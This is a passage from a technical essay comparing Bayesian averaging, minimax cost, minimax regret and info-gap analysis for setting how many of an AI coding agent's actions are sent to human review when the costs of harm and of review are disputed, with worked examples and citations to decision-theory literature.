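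Similarly, a 50% probability that customers' losses count is not the probability of an event the company could investigate, so the company could not save 550 reviews a day by settling the ratio. The average can also present one party's values as a neutral estimate. If two parties with equal weight put the ratio at 100 and 10,000, the mean is 5,050. If the second party raises its figure to 100,000, the mean rises to 50,050. The first party can lower the original mean only to 5,000, even by cutting its figure to zero, so anyone who knows that the company will average the figures has a reason to exaggerate harm.

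A Bayesian can reply that the company has to set some threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio. A company that refuses to assign weights still judges between the parties, but without saying so. The weights can instead represent how much say each party has. The company then minimises a weighted sum of the costs as the parties see them, and the arithmetic stays the same.

This reply justifies the calculation but not the weights, which would have to come from a vote, a contract or a manager's decision. The calculation also needs a common unit for the two parties' costs. Counting both in dollars with a $2 review gives a ratio of 5,050, but giving both parties the same harm cost and letting the review cost differ gives 198. In a factual dispute, the company can check which cost is uncertain, but in a dispute about values, the choice of unit decides how much influence each party has. Dollars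 are a reasonable choice if both parties would pay for reviews from the same budget.

Averaging over the facts separately for each set of values narrows the range of plausible ratios. Suppose everyone agrees that half of harmful actions cost $285 in lost work and half cause the outage, which costs the company $2,136, or $102,756 if customers' losses are included. With a $1.97 review, the mean ratio is about 610 if only the company's losses count and about 26,200 if customers' losses count too. These two ratios differ by a factor of 43, compared with 360 for the original low and high estimates.

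## Minimax cost and minimax regret

Minimax rules need only the range of plausible ratios, not the probabilities that averaging requires. They pick the option whose worst result in that range is the least bad.

Let C(t, R) be the average cost per action with threshold t if the true ratio is R, and let C*(R) be the lowest average cost any threshold could achieve at that ratio. The *minimax cost* threshold minimizes the maximum of C(t, R) over R, while the *minimax regret* threshold minimizes the maximum over R of the regret, C(t, R) − C*(R).

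Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defined a minimax solution as a decision rule with the smallest maximum risk, where risk includes the expected loss from a wrong decision and the cost of gathering data. He considered such a rule reasonable when prior probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. Savage (1972, first published 1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, instead compared each act with the best act for the true state of the world. He called the difference "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional a word, but it is now commonly called regret.

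Savage criticised minimax cost as "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 but exempted minimax regret from the charge, according to lecture slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a disaster that is expensive whatever the planner does. Minimax cost picks the option that does slightly better in the disaster, even if it does much worse in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives the disaster little weight, because the choice hardly affects its cost. In a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.343 with minimax cost and 0.329 with minimax regret.

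### Minimax cost adopts an extreme ratio

Suppose a review costs $2 and the harm cost is between $200 and $20,000. Whatever the threshold, unreviewed actions cost the most if the harm cost is $20,000, so the worst case is always a ratio of 10,000. Minimax cost therefore gives the threshold that is best for that ratio, which is the threshold the party with the high estimate wants. The log-uniform agent's review rate is then 67%.

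Now suppose the harm cost is $20,000 and the review cost is between $2 and $200. The ratio still lies between 100 and 10,000, but the worst case is always the $200 review. The ratio under minimax cost is therefore 100, and the review rate falls to 33%. The same rule gives either the lowest or the highest review rate in the disputed range, depending on which cost is uncertain.

If both costs are uncertain and vary independently, the worst case combines the highest harm cost with the highest review cost. The highest documented figures are $102,756 for harm and $8.31 for review, which give a ratio of about 12,400.

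The rule can also make evidence useless, because it uses only the worst case. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between treatments when even unlimited data could not settle which is better. It proves that the equivalent rule for benefits, which maximises worst-case welfare, keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. Similarly, a year of low-cost incidents would not change an approval gate's threshold unless it led the parties to remove 10,000 from the range.

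### The minimax-regret threshold

For the log-uniform agent with a known review cost, the regret from using a ratio r when the true ratio is R is (x − 1 − ln x)/13.8 reviews per action, where x = R/r. This is zero when R equals r and grows as R moves away from r in either direction, so the worst case is always one end of the range. Raising r reduces the regret at the top end, R2, and increases it at the bottom end, R1. The larger of the two regrets is therefore smallest when they are equal:

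R2/r − 1 − ln(R2/r) = R1/r − 1 − ln(R1/r).

The −1 and ln r terms cancel, leaving (R2 − R1)/r = ln R2 − ln R1, so

r = (R2 − R1)/ln(R2/R1).

For ratios from 100 to 10,000, r is about 2,150.

| Ratio used | Review rate | Worst regret, in reviews per action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 6.83 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 2,150 | 56% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.26 |

With 10,000 actions a day and reviews that cost $2 each, the worst regret is about $3,100 a day at a ratio of 2,150 and $137,000 a day at a ratio of 100. Savage thought minimax regret was acceptable mainly when its worst regret is small compared with the possible losses from other serious options. For the coding agent, minimax regret clearly meets that condition when compared with using the low estimate, but only weakly when compared with using the high one, whose worst regret is 1.7 times as large.

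The formula gives the same ratio as averaging over a log-uniform belief, but this is a coincidence of the chosen distributions. The Bayesian ratio depends on what people believe about harm and not on how the risk scores are spread. The minimax-regret ratio depends on the spread of the scores and not on anyone's beliefs within the range. Repeating the calculation for the other illustrative distributions separates the two:

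| Distribution of risk scores | Review rate at the Bayesian ratio (2,150) | Minimax-regret ratio | Review rate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 56% | 2,150 | 56% | 0.15 |
| Power law | 2.1% | 3,850 | 3.9% | 0.03 |
| Lognormal | 25% | 2,700 | 29% | 0.22 |
| Two clusters | 1% | any in the range | 1% | 0 |

### The probabilities hidden in the rule

Wald proved that, under general conditions, a minimax solution also minimises the average cost for a particular set of probabilities, which he called the least favourable prior. For the coding agent, this prior puts all its weight on the two ends of the range. Its mean ratio must equal the minimax-regret ratio r, so the probability of the high end is (r − 100)/9,900, which is 21% for log-uniform scores, 27% for lognormal scores and 38% for the power law. A company that replaced its scorer would therefore act as if its beliefs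 about harm had changed, even though a new scorer provides no evidence about what a lost database costs.

The hidden probabilities can also contradict what everyone believes. Suppose the parties agree that the ratio has a 99% chance of being 100 and a 1% chance of being 10,000. Using the mean ratio, 199, gives the log-uniform agent an average regret of 0.047 reviews per action. Minimax regret still gives a ratio of 2,150, with a regret of 0.15 whichever ratio is correct. Protecting against the unlikely case therefore raises the company's average regret by about 1,100 reviews a day.

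Savage made this point with a bet. Someone offers you even money that petrol and diesel engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, you would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although in the early 1950s anyone would have been happy to bet against obsolescence. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his time.

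In an approval gate without risk scores, the counterpart of the coin toss is to review a random share of actions. With a base rate of 0.1%, reviewing nothing has a regret of 0 at a ratio of 100 and 9 reviews per action at a ratio of 10,000. Reviewing everything has regrets of 0.9 and 0. If the company reviews a random share w of its actions, the regrets are 0.9w and 9(1 − w), which are equal when w is about 91%. The worst regret is then 0.82, compared with 0.9 for reviewing everything. Minimizing the average cost never requires a mixture, because a mixture's average cost can't be lower than that of the best policy in it.

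Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives the minimax-regret rule for choosing between two policies from limited data. This rule is also randomised when the range of possible effects is wide compared with the sampling noise. A company might find it hard to explain to a customer that a harmful action went unreviewed because of a random draw.

### The dispute moves to the ends of the range

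Like the log-uniform mean, the minimax-regret ratio is more sensitive to the top of the range than to the bottom. Raising the top to 100,000 gives a ratio of about 14,500 and lifts the log-uniform agent's review rate from 56% to 69%, while lowering the bottom to 10 reduces the rate only to 53%. A party that wants more reviews therefore needs to show only that nobody can rule out severe harm, not that such harm is likely.

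The ratios from wages and outages were 140, 1,100 and 52,000. Minimax regret gives a ratio of about 8,800 and a review rate of 66%. The middle estimate has no effect, although it rests on the fewest assumptions about customers. The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of customers behind the high estimate:

| Assumed customers | Highest ratio | Minimax-regret ratio | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
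| 10 | 6,200 | 1,600 | 53% |
| 100 | 52,000 | 8,800 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 63,000 | 80% |

Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If a decision consists of choosing n numbers, and the costs or regrets are suitably well-behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. An approval gate requires choosing one number, the threshold, so at most two scenarios determine the choice, however many the parties discuss. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who adopt minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

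When there are only a few options, a small change in the range of plausible cost ratios can greatly change the share of actions sent for review. One example assumes perfect reviewers and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with four options: reviewing nothing, reviewing everything, and each of the two settings of Claude Code's auto mode. If the plausible ratios run from 100 to 10,000, minimax regret selects the first stage alone, which sends 8.6% of actions to a person. If the top of the range is above about 29,000, it selects reviewing everything.

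Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners limit the probabilities without fixing them, for example by agreeing that an extreme scenario is less likely than a core one. They then minimise the worst average regret that those limits allow. Suppose the log-uniform agent's parties consider ratios of 100, 10,000 and 100,000, and agree only that 100,000 is at most a tenth as likely as 10,000. The resulting ratio falls from 14,500 to about 3,800, and the review rate falls from 69% to 60%. The parties still have to agree on the limit of a tenth, but that may be easier than agreeing on every probability.

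### Which cost to hold fixed

As with averaging, the answer changes if the harm cost is known and the review cost is uncertain. Dividing the earlier regret formula by R converts it from units of a review to units of harm, and the two ends of the range then have equal regrets when

[1 + ln(R1/r)]/R1 = [1 + ln(R2/r)]/R2.

Solving for r gives

ln r = 1 + (R2 ln R1 − R1 ln R2)/(R2 − R1).

For ratios from 100 to 10,000, r is about 260 and the review rate is 40%, compared with 56% when the harm cost was uncertain. Averaging over a log-uniform belief gave a ratio of 465 in this case, so the two methods no longer agree.

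The bottom of the range now matters most. When the range is wide, r is slightly less than 2.7 times the lowest ratio. Raising the top to 100,000 increases r only to 270, but lowering the bottom to 10 reduces r to 27 and the review rate to 24%.

Using the wrong version can make the worst regret much higher. If only the harm cost is uncertain, a ratio of 260 has a worst regret of 2.45 reviews per action, 16 times that of a ratio of 2,150. If the harm cost is known to be $20,000 and a review costs between $2 and $200, a ratio of 2,150 has a worst regret of about $31 per action, compared with $5 for a ratio of 260.

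The company could avoid the choice of unit by measuring regret as a percentage of the lowest achievable cost. For the log-uniform agent, this gives a ratio of about 1,600 and a review rate of 53%, and the company never pays more than about 33% above the minimum. But this measure treats an extra 33% on a small bill the same as an extra 33% on a large one, which a company worried about its total losses may not want.

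### Classifiers for several cost estimates

The parties may disagree about both the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) consider a finite list of cost matrices, each with a value for both costs, and look for the classifier with the smallest worst-case total cost.

They first delete every matrix that another one *dominates*, meaning that neither cost in the deleted matrix is higher than in the other. If one matrix dominates all the others, the solution depends on it alone. This happened when only the harm cost was uncertain, because the matrix with the $20,000 estimate dominated the rest.

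If several matrices remain, the possible classifiers can be ordered from the one with the fewest false alarms to the one with the fewest misses. Under each matrix, the total cost follows a curve that falls to a minimum along this order and then rises. The company wants the minimax classifier, which is at the point where the highest of these curves is lowest. Wang and Tang prove that this point is either the minimum of one curve or a crossing where one curve is falling and another is rising. The minimax classifier is therefore either the best one for a single matrix or the minimax classifier for a pair. With 20 matrices, the company can solve 20 single problems and 190 pairs instead of weighing all 20 matrices at once.

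The proof assumes that the trade-off curve between false alarms and misses is convex. If it isn't, the convex hull that Provost and Fawcett use can replace it.

As an example, let one party put the review cost at $2 and the harm cost at $20,000, for a ratio of 10,000. Another party counts the disruption to a senior engineer's work and puts the review cost at $20, but trusts the backups and puts the harm cost at $2,000, for a ratio of 100. Neither estimate dominates. The log-uniform agent would cost them these amounts per action:

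| Ratio used | First party's cost | Second party's cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15.14 | $8.11 | $15.14 |
| 190 | $8.36 | $8.36 | $8.36 |
| 10,000 | $1.48 | $13.35 | $13.35 |

The minimax solution is at the crossing, with a ratio of about 190 and a review rate of 38%.

Wang and Tang use this kind of case to criticise the method in Liu and Zhou's *Learning with Cost Intervals* (2010), which trains a classifier when only a range for the cost of a miss is known. The method sets the cost of a false alarm to 1 and mainly minimises the total cost at the top of the range, and secondarily the total cost at the middle. In Liu and Zhou's experiments, it did significantly better than training on the minimum, mean or maximum cost alone.

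To use this method, the two parties would have to divide their figures by their own review costs, giving 1 and 10,000 for the first and 1 and 100 for the second. With only one cost matrix, rescaling doesn't change the decision, because only the ratio matters. But Wang and Tang object that rescaling different matrices by different amounts makes their total costs no longer comparable. Here, rescaling makes the first party's estimate dominate, so a worst-case rule would use a ratio of 10,000, which costs the second party $13.35 per action instead of $8.36. The objection doesn't apply if everyone agrees on the review cost, because then there is nothing to rescale.

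Wang and Tang tested their approach on ten public datasets with 3 to 20 random cost matrices. They compared it with training one classifier per matrix and keeping the one with the lowest worst-case cost, and with a direct search over all the matrices. On German credit data with 20 matrices, the worst-case costs on test data were 451 for their approach, 506 for one classifier per matrix and 1,017 for the direct search. Their approach was never significantly worse than either alternative. In theory, the direct search should do as well as their approach, and Wang and Tang attribute its poor results to their simple training procedure.

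### When an extra option changes the choice

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, even if nobody would choose the new one. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised it in 1954, according to the cemmap slides. The reversal happens easily with the log-uniform agent. Suppose the company is considering policies A and B, which review 55% and 63% of actions, and someone then proposes policy C, which reviews 33%.

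| Policy | Daily cost at a ratio of 100 | Daily cost at a ratio of 10,000 | Worst regret, A and B only | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11,100 | $18,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| B | $12,600 | $15,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| C | $8,100 | $151,400 | not available | $136,400 |

When the only options are A and B, the company chooses B. Policy C is far too risky to adopt, but it would be the cheapest if the ratio were 100. Adding it as an option raises B's regret at that ratio from $1,500 to $4,500, so the company switches to A even though neither A nor B has changed.

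This gives people a way to manipulate the decision. A manager who wants fewer reviews could propose C just to move the company from B to A. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the cheapest in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. They worry about this in public infrastructure, where competing firms propose the projects. Britain's National Grid uses a minimax-regret analysis each year to help decide which network reinforcements to start.

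They also show that pairwise comparisons can go in a circle, with each of three options losing to another. Dividing a decision into parts can also change the result. For example, suppose two teams are each considering a gate that wastes 3 units if harm is mild and saves 4 if it is severe. Each team on its own would install the gate, because its worst regret is 3 with the gate and 4 without it. A manager deciding for both teams would install only one gate, because the worst regret is 4 with one gate, 6 with two and 8 with none.

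No adjustment to the formula removes the problem entirely. Anderson and Zachary consider continuous rules based on regrets, with at least three options to choose from. They prove that if a third option never affects how such a rule ranks two others, the rule minimises expected cost for some set of probabilities. A company that finds these reversals unacceptable therefore has to go back to averaging.

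Defenders of minimax regret question whether C is irrelevant. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply the rule. Under one of them, if every scenario has an existing option at least as good as the new one, adding the new option must not change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, so Policy C can affect the choice only because it would save money at a ratio of 100. Those savings are part of what the company gives up by choosing B.

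The economist Charles Manski is a prominent user of the rule. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski 2022) uses maximum regret to evaluate medical decisions based on estimated probabilities of illness. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2025) still focuses on minimax regret, motivated by the concern that policy analysis often relies on assumptions too strong to be credible. Someone who shares that concern can reply that inventing probabilities is worse than an occasional reversal. A company chooses among the options it has, and its choice from a different list may not matter.

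That reply is more convincing for an approval gate if the company compares every threshold of its scorer instead of a few proposed policies. Policy C is then already on the list, and nobody can gain by proposing another threshold. A new scorer or a new kind of review could still change the choice, but it would also be a real alternative.

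## Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis requires only a best estimate of the ratio and a limit on the acceptable loss. Unlike minimax rules, it doesn't require a highest plausible ratio, which people who disagree about harm may not be able to agree on. It measures how far the true ratio can be from the estimate before a policy's loss exceeds the limit. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it from a theory of mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The name is short for "information gap", the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make an ideal choice.

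### Robustness and opportuneness

*Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) starts with a family of nested sets around the best estimate. For the review problem, U(α) is the set of cost ratios within a distance α of the estimate. U(0) contains only the estimate, and each larger α gives a set that contains all the smaller ones. Nobody has to know how large α really is, and the family usually has no largest set.

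Let C(v, R) be the average cost per action if the company reviews a share v of actions and the true ratio is R. Let L be the loss limit, the highest acceptable cost. The *robustness* of a review rate is the largest distance at which its cost is certain to stay within the limit:

robustness(v) = largest α for which the highest C(v, R) in U(α) is at most L.

If a review rate's cost exceeds the limit even at the best estimate, its robustness is zero. The company accepts any cost within the limit and maximises its protection against error instead of minimising cost. Ben-Haim calls this approach "satisficing", a word he takes from the social scientist Herbert Simon.

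Errors in the estimate can also be favourable. Let W be a cost well below L that would be a welcome surprise. The *opportuneness* of a review rate is the smallest distance at which that cost becomes possible:

opportuneness(v) = smallest α for which the lowest C(v, R) in U(α) is at most W.

High robustness is good, and so is a low opportuneness value, because it means a small error in the estimate could bring the better result.

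*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies both functions to a chemical spill above an aquifer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The decision is how much of the contaminant to dig out, and the uncertain quantity is how fast the rest will reach the water. L is the legal limit on the concentration, and W is a stricter health standard that the law doesn't require.

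### The most robust review rate

No known study applies info-gap analysis to the review of AI agents' actions, so this example is only an illustration. It uses a perfect reviewer and risk scores distributed log-uniformly from one in a million to 1. The best estimate of the cost ratio is 1,000, and the loss limit per action is 0.8 times the cost of a review. U(α) contains every ratio within a factor of 10^α of 1,000, so U(1) runs from 100 to 10,000.

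A review rate of v puts the threshold at t = 10^(−6v). The density of scores is 1/(13.8p), so the expected harm from unreviewed actions is R times the integral of p/(13.8p) from one in a million to t. Adding the cost of the reviews gives

C(v, R) = v + R(t − 0.000001)/13.8.

At a review rate of 50%, the threshold is 0.001 and the cost at the best estimate is 0.5 + 0.07 = 0.57. The cost rises with R, so only ratios above the estimate can break the limit. Setting the cost to 0.8 and solving for R gives the highest ratio that a review rate tolerates:

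highest R = 13.8(0.8 − v)/(t − 0.000001).

| Review rate | Cost at a ratio of 1,000 | Highest ratio tolerated | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.69 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 4,100 | 4.1 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 18,600 | 19 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 23,800 | 24 |
| 79% | 0.79 | 8,000 | 8.0 |

More reviewing protects against a higher ratio up to a point. Beyond it, the reviews themselves use up so much of the limit that little is left for harm. Differentiating the formula puts the maximum where

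0.8 − v = (1 − 0.000001/t)/13.8,

which gives a review rate of 72.9%. Substituting this back into the formula makes the highest tolerated ratio exactly 1/t. The most robust policy is therefore the one that would be cheapest if the ratio were 23,800, the ratio at which even the cheapest policy costs 0.8.

That calculation does not use the company's best estimate of the cost ratio. If the estimate were 140 instead of 1,000, 73% would still be the most robust review rate, but it would tolerate a ratio 170 times the estimate instead of 24 times.

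Maximising robustness isn't worth the cost here. A review rate of 70% still tolerates 22 times the estimate, and if the ratio is 1,000 and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, it saves the cost of about 280 reviews a day. Ben-Haim (2012) points out in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that robustness is often nearly flat around its maximum, so giving up a little of it can greatly improve the chance of a favourable surprise.

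The two functions can also conflict. Suppose a cost of 0.45 would be a welcome surprise. No policy that reviews 45% or more of actions can achieve it, because the reviews alone cost too much. The most opportune review rate is 38%, which achieves it if the true ratio is 184 (the estimate divided by 5.4) or lower. But at this review rate, the cost exceeds the limit of 0.8 if the true ratio is 8% above the estimate. Ben-Haim expects most people to resolve such conflicts in favour of robustness and to use opportuneness for fine-tuning.

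### What the loss limit decides

The most robust review rate depends heavily on the limit:

| Loss limit | Most robust review rate | Highest ratio tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53% | 1,500 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 5,900 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 23,800 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 102,000 |
| 1 | 100% | any |

If the loss limit is below 0.57, no policy meets it, even at the best estimate of the ratio. Above that, raising the limit by 0.1 raises the review rate by about ten percentage points. A company willing to accept a larger loss reviews more because the method spends the whole allowance on protection. At a limit of 0.8, the company spends 0.73 on reviews even if the ratio turns out to be 1,000 and the remaining harm costs only 0.003.

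If a cost of 1 is acceptable, reviewing every action is acceptable at any cost ratio. A perfect reviewer stops all the harm, so the cost is one review per action whether a lost database is worth $200 or $20 million. Ben-Haim describes the same situation in a choice between a familiar technology with a certain outcome and a promising one with an uncertain outcome. Keeping the familiar technology is certain to succeed if its outcome is good enough and certain to fail if it isn't.

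This guarantee no longer holds if reviewers miss even 1% of harm. The average score in the example is 7.2%, so reviewing everything would then cost 1 + 0.00072R, or 1.72 at the best estimate of R. The cheapest policy at that estimate costs 1.30, so no review rate meets a limit of 0.8 or 1.

Robustness also depends on the spread of risk scores. A limit of 0.8 is about 40% above the lowest cost at the best estimate. With the same 40% allowance, the most robust policy for the power-law agent stays within its limit only up to a ratio of 1.5 times the estimate, because that agent's harm is concentrated in the many low-scoring actions, which are expensive to review.

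For the two-cluster agent, robustness is only 1.8 times the estimate, even though the same policy is cheapest throughout the disputed range. Low robustness can therefore mean that harm would be expensive under every affordable policy, even when the company is at no risk of choosing the wrong review rate. Minimax regret distinguishes this case from a real risk of choosing the wrong rate, because it counts only the costs that a better choice would have avoided.

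In some fields the limit has an obvious source, such as a regulator, as with the spill, or a budget. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019) surveys uses in electricity markets, where a buyer can ask how large a price rise a given budget would cover. An approval gate has no such standard. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, with reviews at $2 each, a limit of 0.8 is $16,000 a day, and most companies would find it hard to say why $14,000 is too strict or $18,000 too lax. But those two limits lead to review rates of 63% and 84%, so the parties could end up arguing about the limit instead of the ratio.

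The limit is more useful if the parties vary it. Ben-Haim calls it a free parameter and expects people to adjust it as they see how much robustness each value gives. The parties can also look for a policy that both would accept even if they still disagree about the ratio. For example, if they agree that the ratio is at most 10,000, any review rate from 59% to 78% keeps the cost within 0.8.

### Two uncertain costs

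So far, only the harm cost has been uncertain. Suppose the best estimates are $2 for a review and $2,000 for a harm, the limit on total cost is $1.60 per action, and either cost could be up to k times its estimate. In the worst case, both costs are k times their estimates, so the total is too. The most robust policy is then the cheapest one at the best estimates.

| Review rate | Largest k tolerated |
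|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 |
| 67% | 1.19 |
| 73% | 1.09 |

The ranking of these three review rates is the reverse of the earlier one, although the best estimates and the limit are the same. The only change is in which departures from the estimates belong in the same set. The most robust review rate now depends on the company's best estimate of the harm cost. If that estimate were $20,000 instead of $2,000, the most robust rate would be 67% instead of 50%.

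Treating equal percentage errors in the review cost and the harm cost as equally large is a strong assumption, because a company can find out within a week how long its reviews take but may never learn what a rare disaster costs. The company could let the harm cost vary more widely than the review cost, but deciding how much more would require another judgment about harm.

### Sniedovich's criticism

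Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has made two main objections. The first is that the method isn't new. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007), he proves that it is a special case of Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. Minimax cost is the same rule applied to costs instead of payoffs.

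The proof treats the problem as a game in which the company chooses a review rate and a distance α, and an imaginary opponent then picks the ratio in U(α) that is worst for the company. The company's payoff is α if the cost stays within the limit and zero otherwise. The opponent can reduce the payoff to zero whenever U(α) contains a ratio that pushes the cost over the limit, so the company does best by choosing the review rate with the highest robustness and setting α equal to that robustness.

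Sniedovich's more serious objection is that under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and probably far from the truth, so protection against values near it may be worthless. If the estimate is good enough to make nearby values relevant, the uncertainty isn't severe. He also proves that the result stays the same however far the possible values extend beyond the most robust policy's limit of tolerance. In the review example, 73% is the most robust rate whether the ratio could reach 30,000 or 30 million. The margin of 24 times the estimate doesn't reach the high documented ratio of 52,000.

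He illustrates the problem with two investments and a required return of 10. With estimated returns of 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% of the money in the first investment and has a robustness of 7.2. With estimates of 20 and 20, it splits the money equally and has a robustness of 14.1. Robustness almost doubles because the investor made a different guess, and under severe uncertainty the investor has no reason to prefer either guess.

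In the review example, if only the harm cost is uncertain, a poor estimate changes the reported margin but not the most robust review rate. The objection then applies to the claim of safety but not to the choice of review rate. If both costs are uncertain, the objection applies to that choice as well.

### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) concedes part of the first objection in a list of frequently asked questions. An observer can always describe a robust choice as a maximin choice by assuming that the person who made it had a suitable range in mind. But someone who actually has a range in mind can get different answers from info-gap analysis and maximin.

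For example, suppose the company is choosing between review rates of 50% and 67% and believes that the ratio could be as high as 10,000. The worst-case cost is 1.22 for 50% and 0.74 for 67%, so minimax cost selects 67%. If the company can't accept a cost above 0.68, both policies exceed the limit at a ratio of 10,000. But 50% stays within it up to a ratio of 2,500, and 67% only up to 1,900, so info-gap analysis selects 50%. The two policies are equally robust at a limit of about 0.685, and at higher limits info-gap analysis also selects 67%.

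This shows that the methods can give different results when they use the same range, but it doesn't refute Sniedovich's proof. In his maximin problem, the company also chooses α, and the payoff is α instead of the saving in cost. Both claims can be true because they compare info-gap analysis with different maximin problems.

Ben-Haim replies to the second objection that the analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be, without assuming it is correct, and that the sets usually expand without limit. In 2012, he called Sniedovich's criticism "tendentious" and argued that a large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range of errors, and a small one only near the estimate. In his view, deciding how much robustness is enough is a value judgment.

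That answers the objection that the method relies blindly on the estimate, but it doesn't show how the margin compares with the errors people actually make. A margin of a factor of 24 would be ample for an estimate of what a review costs, but may be too small for an estimate of what a disaster costs. Judging whether the margin is large enough requires some idea of how large the true ratio could be, which the method was supposed to do without.

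Ben-Haim's proxy theorems offer a stronger defence than the size of the margin because they don't depend on the estimate. Under certain conditions, the most robust choice is also the most likely to succeed, even though nobody knows the probabilities. The review example satisfies these conditions when only the harm cost is uncertain. A review rate of 73% keeps the cost within the limit of 0.8 whenever the ratio is at most 23,800, and every other review rate fails at some lower ratio. So no other rate has a better chance of meeting the limit, whatever anyone believes about the ratio.

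But a policy with a high chance of success can have a high average cost. If the company holds a log-uniform belief over ratios from 100 to 10,000, the policy with the lowest average cost reviews 56% of actions and has a 93% chance of meeting the limit. Reviewing 59% raises the chance to 100% and adds an average cost equivalent to about 70 reviews a day. Maximising robustness means reviewing 73%, which also gives a 100% chance but adds the equivalent of about 1,080 reviews a day, because it protects against ratios between 10,000 and 23,800 that the company considers impossible.

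The dispute has continued. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), a page on Sniedovich's website, quotes Ben-Haim's 2006 book as saying that the method is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis", and accuses Ben-Haim of contradicting himself elsewhere. In January 2022, *Review 1-2022* discussed an edited book on decisions under deep uncertainty, with the heading "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making". Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, a bibliography of the field, lists a chapter by Ben-Haim in that book. It also lists a letter by the ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan, who write in its title that the method "fills a gap in ecological applications".

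### A comparison with other methods in animal testing

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap analysis with two other methods on a problem much like an approval gate. An inspector must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², so ten tests cost 81,000. Destroying a herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and letting an infected herd through costs 10 million. The uncertain quantity is the probability that any one animal is infected.

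They took zero as the starting point, so each set contains all the infection probabilities from zero up to some maximum. The most robust number of tests depends on the limit on expected cost:

| Limit on expected cost | Animals tested | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
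| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

As in the review example, a looser limit leads to more checking. A Bayesian analysis with an average infection probability of 0.16% also gave ten tests, at an expected cost of 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling find this agreement unsurprising because both analyses assumed a similar level of uncertainty.

The third method uses *imprecise probability*, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Under its *maximality* rule, an option is unacceptable only if some other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set. If the infection probability could be anything up to 0.148%, any number of tests from one to ten is acceptable. The info-gap choice was ten, and it was likewise the largest acceptable number for all eight upper limits tested.

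They prove that the info-gap choice is the same as the minimax-cost choice for a particular set if the lowest achievable worst-case cost rises as the sets grow and the loss limit equals that cost for that set. Every minimax-cost choice is then also acceptable under the maximality rule. In the review example, a limit of 0.8 leads to the same review rate as minimax cost with a highest ratio of 23,800, which is consistent with the theorem.

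When these conditions fail, either method can miss a difference that matters. In one of the paper's examples, the costs of two options jump past the limit at the same distance from the estimate, so info-gap analysis rates them equally, although one always has the lower cost. In another, two options both cost nothing within the set that minimax cost considers, but one still costs nothing well beyond that set. Minimax cost rates these two equally, while info-gap analysis ranks the safer one higher.

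However, the fact that a review rate is acceptable under the maximality rule is weak support for choosing it. For cost ratios within a factor of 24 of the best estimate of 1,000, every review rate from 27% to 73% is acceptable, because each has the lowest cost at one of those cost ratios.
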